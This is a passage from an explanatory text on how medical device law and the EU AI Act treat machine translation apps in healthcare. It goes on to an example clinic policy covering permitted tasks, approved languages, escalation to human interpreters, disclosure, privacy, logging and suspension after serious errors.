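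Medical device law mostly does not cover machine translation apps. In the European Union, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment. The EU's 2017 regulation expressly excludes general-purpose software, even when clinicians use it. Britain and Australia also classify software by its maker's intended purpose. Google Translate can therefore be used with patients without any regulator having checked whether it is safe for that use.

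A product sold specifically to hospitals is harder to classify. Its maker can argue that it only carries words between two people, as a telephone does, but that argument is weaker if the product also summarizes symptoms or flags urgent ones. Vendors therefore have a reason to keep translation separate from clinical features, even though an alert when a patient mentions chest pain might make the product safer.

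The EU's AI Act takes largely the same approach. Its strict requirements for high-risk systems cover AI in medical devices that need outside assessment, along with a list of specific uses such as emergency triage. The list does not include ordinary translation of a consultation.

Health services have therefore had to set their own limits. NHS England's 2018 guidance for organizations that buy interpreting for primary care advised against automated online tools such as Google Translate, because nobody could assure their quality. This was reasonable for 2018 software and still is for many languages. But advice to avoid a tool doesn't help staff who use it anyway, and the German and Romanian survey described earlier suggests that many health workers do.

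### What a hospital's own rule should contain

Geneva's health workers limited machine interpreting by topic, Monash Health limited its trial by language, and Contra Costa Health relies mainly on human checks. The example below combines these approaches for an imaginary clinic that has a phone interpreting service.

| Part | Example rule |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Directions, scheduling and comfort questions, plus emergencies until an interpreter joins |
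| Languages | Only those in which the app has passed the clinic's own test, with others allowed in emergencies |
| Escalation | Call an interpreter if the patient asks, if two attempts at a sentence fail, or if the talk turns to diagnosis, consent, medicines or allergies |
| Disclosure | Play a notice, recorded by a person in the patient's language, before first use |
| Privacy | Use only the clinic's contracted app on the clinic's devices |
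| Logging | Note each use in the chart and keep the audio and transcript for 90 days |
| Stopping | Suspend a language after a confirmed serious error until the clinic has reviewed it |

### Tasks and languages

A list of allowed tasks is easy to teach, and it keeps staff from using the app in conversations where one wrong word could do the most damage. But a conversation that begins with an allowed task can move on to one that is not allowed. A rule could also limit how staff use the app. If they ask questions that the patient can answer by nodding, pointing or holding up fingers, the app has to translate only the clinician's speech, which it usually handles better than the patient's. However, patients then cannot mention symptoms that nobody asked about.

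St James's Hospital in Dublin chose a different limit and sought a tool for urgent moments and quick questions about medical history. The best argument for this choice is that interpreters are hardest to get at those moments. But quick questions can still be risky, because a history depends on the patient's answers, and a short question about allergies can be the most important one asked that day.

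A list of approved languages prevents the app from being used in those it translates badly, but speakers of those languages often have no interpreter either. The clinic's two-level rule partly addresses this by allowing unlisted languages in emergencies, when patients and staff would otherwise probably be unable to communicate. However, this means the app is used in its weakest languages when errors are most dangerous. The clinic should therefore pair the second level with a faster way to reach a human interpreter, including through relay interpreting, in which one interpreter works between the patient's language (such as Khmu) and a second language (such as Lao), and another works between the second language and English. The federal definition of a qualified interpreter allows for relay interpreting.

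### Escalation to a human

Calling an interpreter after two failed attempts is sensible because repeating a sentence seldom helps when the app has recognized the words correctly but translated them wrongly. The app often made this kind of error with Urdu in the Toronto test.

Any trigger of this kind misses believable mistranslations. The clinic could instead bring in a phone interpreter at a fixed point in every clinical conversation that began on the app, such as the last three minutes, to confirm allergies, doses and the reasons to come back. The emergency exception for relatives already requires the interpreter who arrives to confirm what the relative conveyed. Three minutes would cost about $2 to $3 at the prices Singh and colleagues used, and $15 at the highest price Haynes was quoted in California.

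Staff should call an interpreter at the start of a visit if one is available, because the law requires them to offer one. The fixed check, which also requires calling an interpreter, is for visits that began without one. It doesn't help patients for whom the phone service never has an interpreter, and they are the ones most likely to have relied on the app for the whole visit.

### Disclosure and privacy

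Telling patients that a machine is translating lets them ask for a human interpreter and gives them a reason to question anything odd. But some patients may say less once they know, as the people interviewed by Huang and colleagues feared, and a general warning that the app makes mistakes doesn't help them spot one. A more useful notice would tell patients that they can have an interpreter for free and that they should speak up if an answer doesn't match their question. It should be spoken, because some patients cannot read.

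Privacy is the strongest argument for an approved app. Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, a company that handles patient information for a hospital normally has to sign a contract to protect it. A nurse's personal copy of a free app usually comes with no such contract. But if a hospital bans personal apps without providing another tool, doctors may keep using them in secret, and then no one can check the translations.

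Machine translation may have one privacy advantage over human interpreters. OCR advises hospitals to find a different interpreter if the interpreter and the patient know each other, which can be difficult when a city has only a few hundred speakers of a language. A patient who wants to discuss HIV or domestic violence may prefer an app to an interpreter who is also a neighbor. But these conversations are among those that most need accurate translation, so a phone interpreter from another city is usually better.

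### Logging and stopping

Without a log, nobody can carry out the check that OCR expects after an emergency. The chart should at least show the language, the product, whether staff offered an interpreter and whether the patient declined. Saving the audio also lets a bilingual reviewer hear what each person said.

Audio is also the most sensitive record a clinic could keep of these patients. Some patients may fear that immigration authorities will obtain the recordings, and hospital lawyers may worry that they will become evidence in lawsuits. Deleting recordings after 90 days, unless someone has reported a problem, reduces both risks. But it also destroys evidence of errors discovered later, such as a missed warning about a slow-growing tumor.

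A log is useful only if someone reviews it. Suppose a clinic has 600 app conversations a month and a bilingual reviewer listens to 30 of them, chosen at random. If one conversation in 100 contains a serious error, a reviewer who recognizes every error has only a 26% chance of finding one in a given month (1 − 0.99^30) and a 97% chance over a year. Random review can show whether a tool is safe enough over time, but it won't catch most individual errors in time to correct them. Staff reports are faster but include only the errors that someone noticed.

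Staff should stop using a translation app in a conversation as soon as they doubt that the patient has understood. The clinic should suspend the app in a language after a confirmed serious error, and after an update until it has retested the app. The argument for automatic suspension is that managers who have come to rely on a cheap tool will be reluctant to withdraw it. But an automatic stop could leave a patient with no language help that night, perhaps because of an error that an interpreter might also have made. The clinic can limit that harm by suspending only the affected language and still allowing emergency use. It also has to name the person who can order a suspension, who should not be the manager whose budget benefits from the app.
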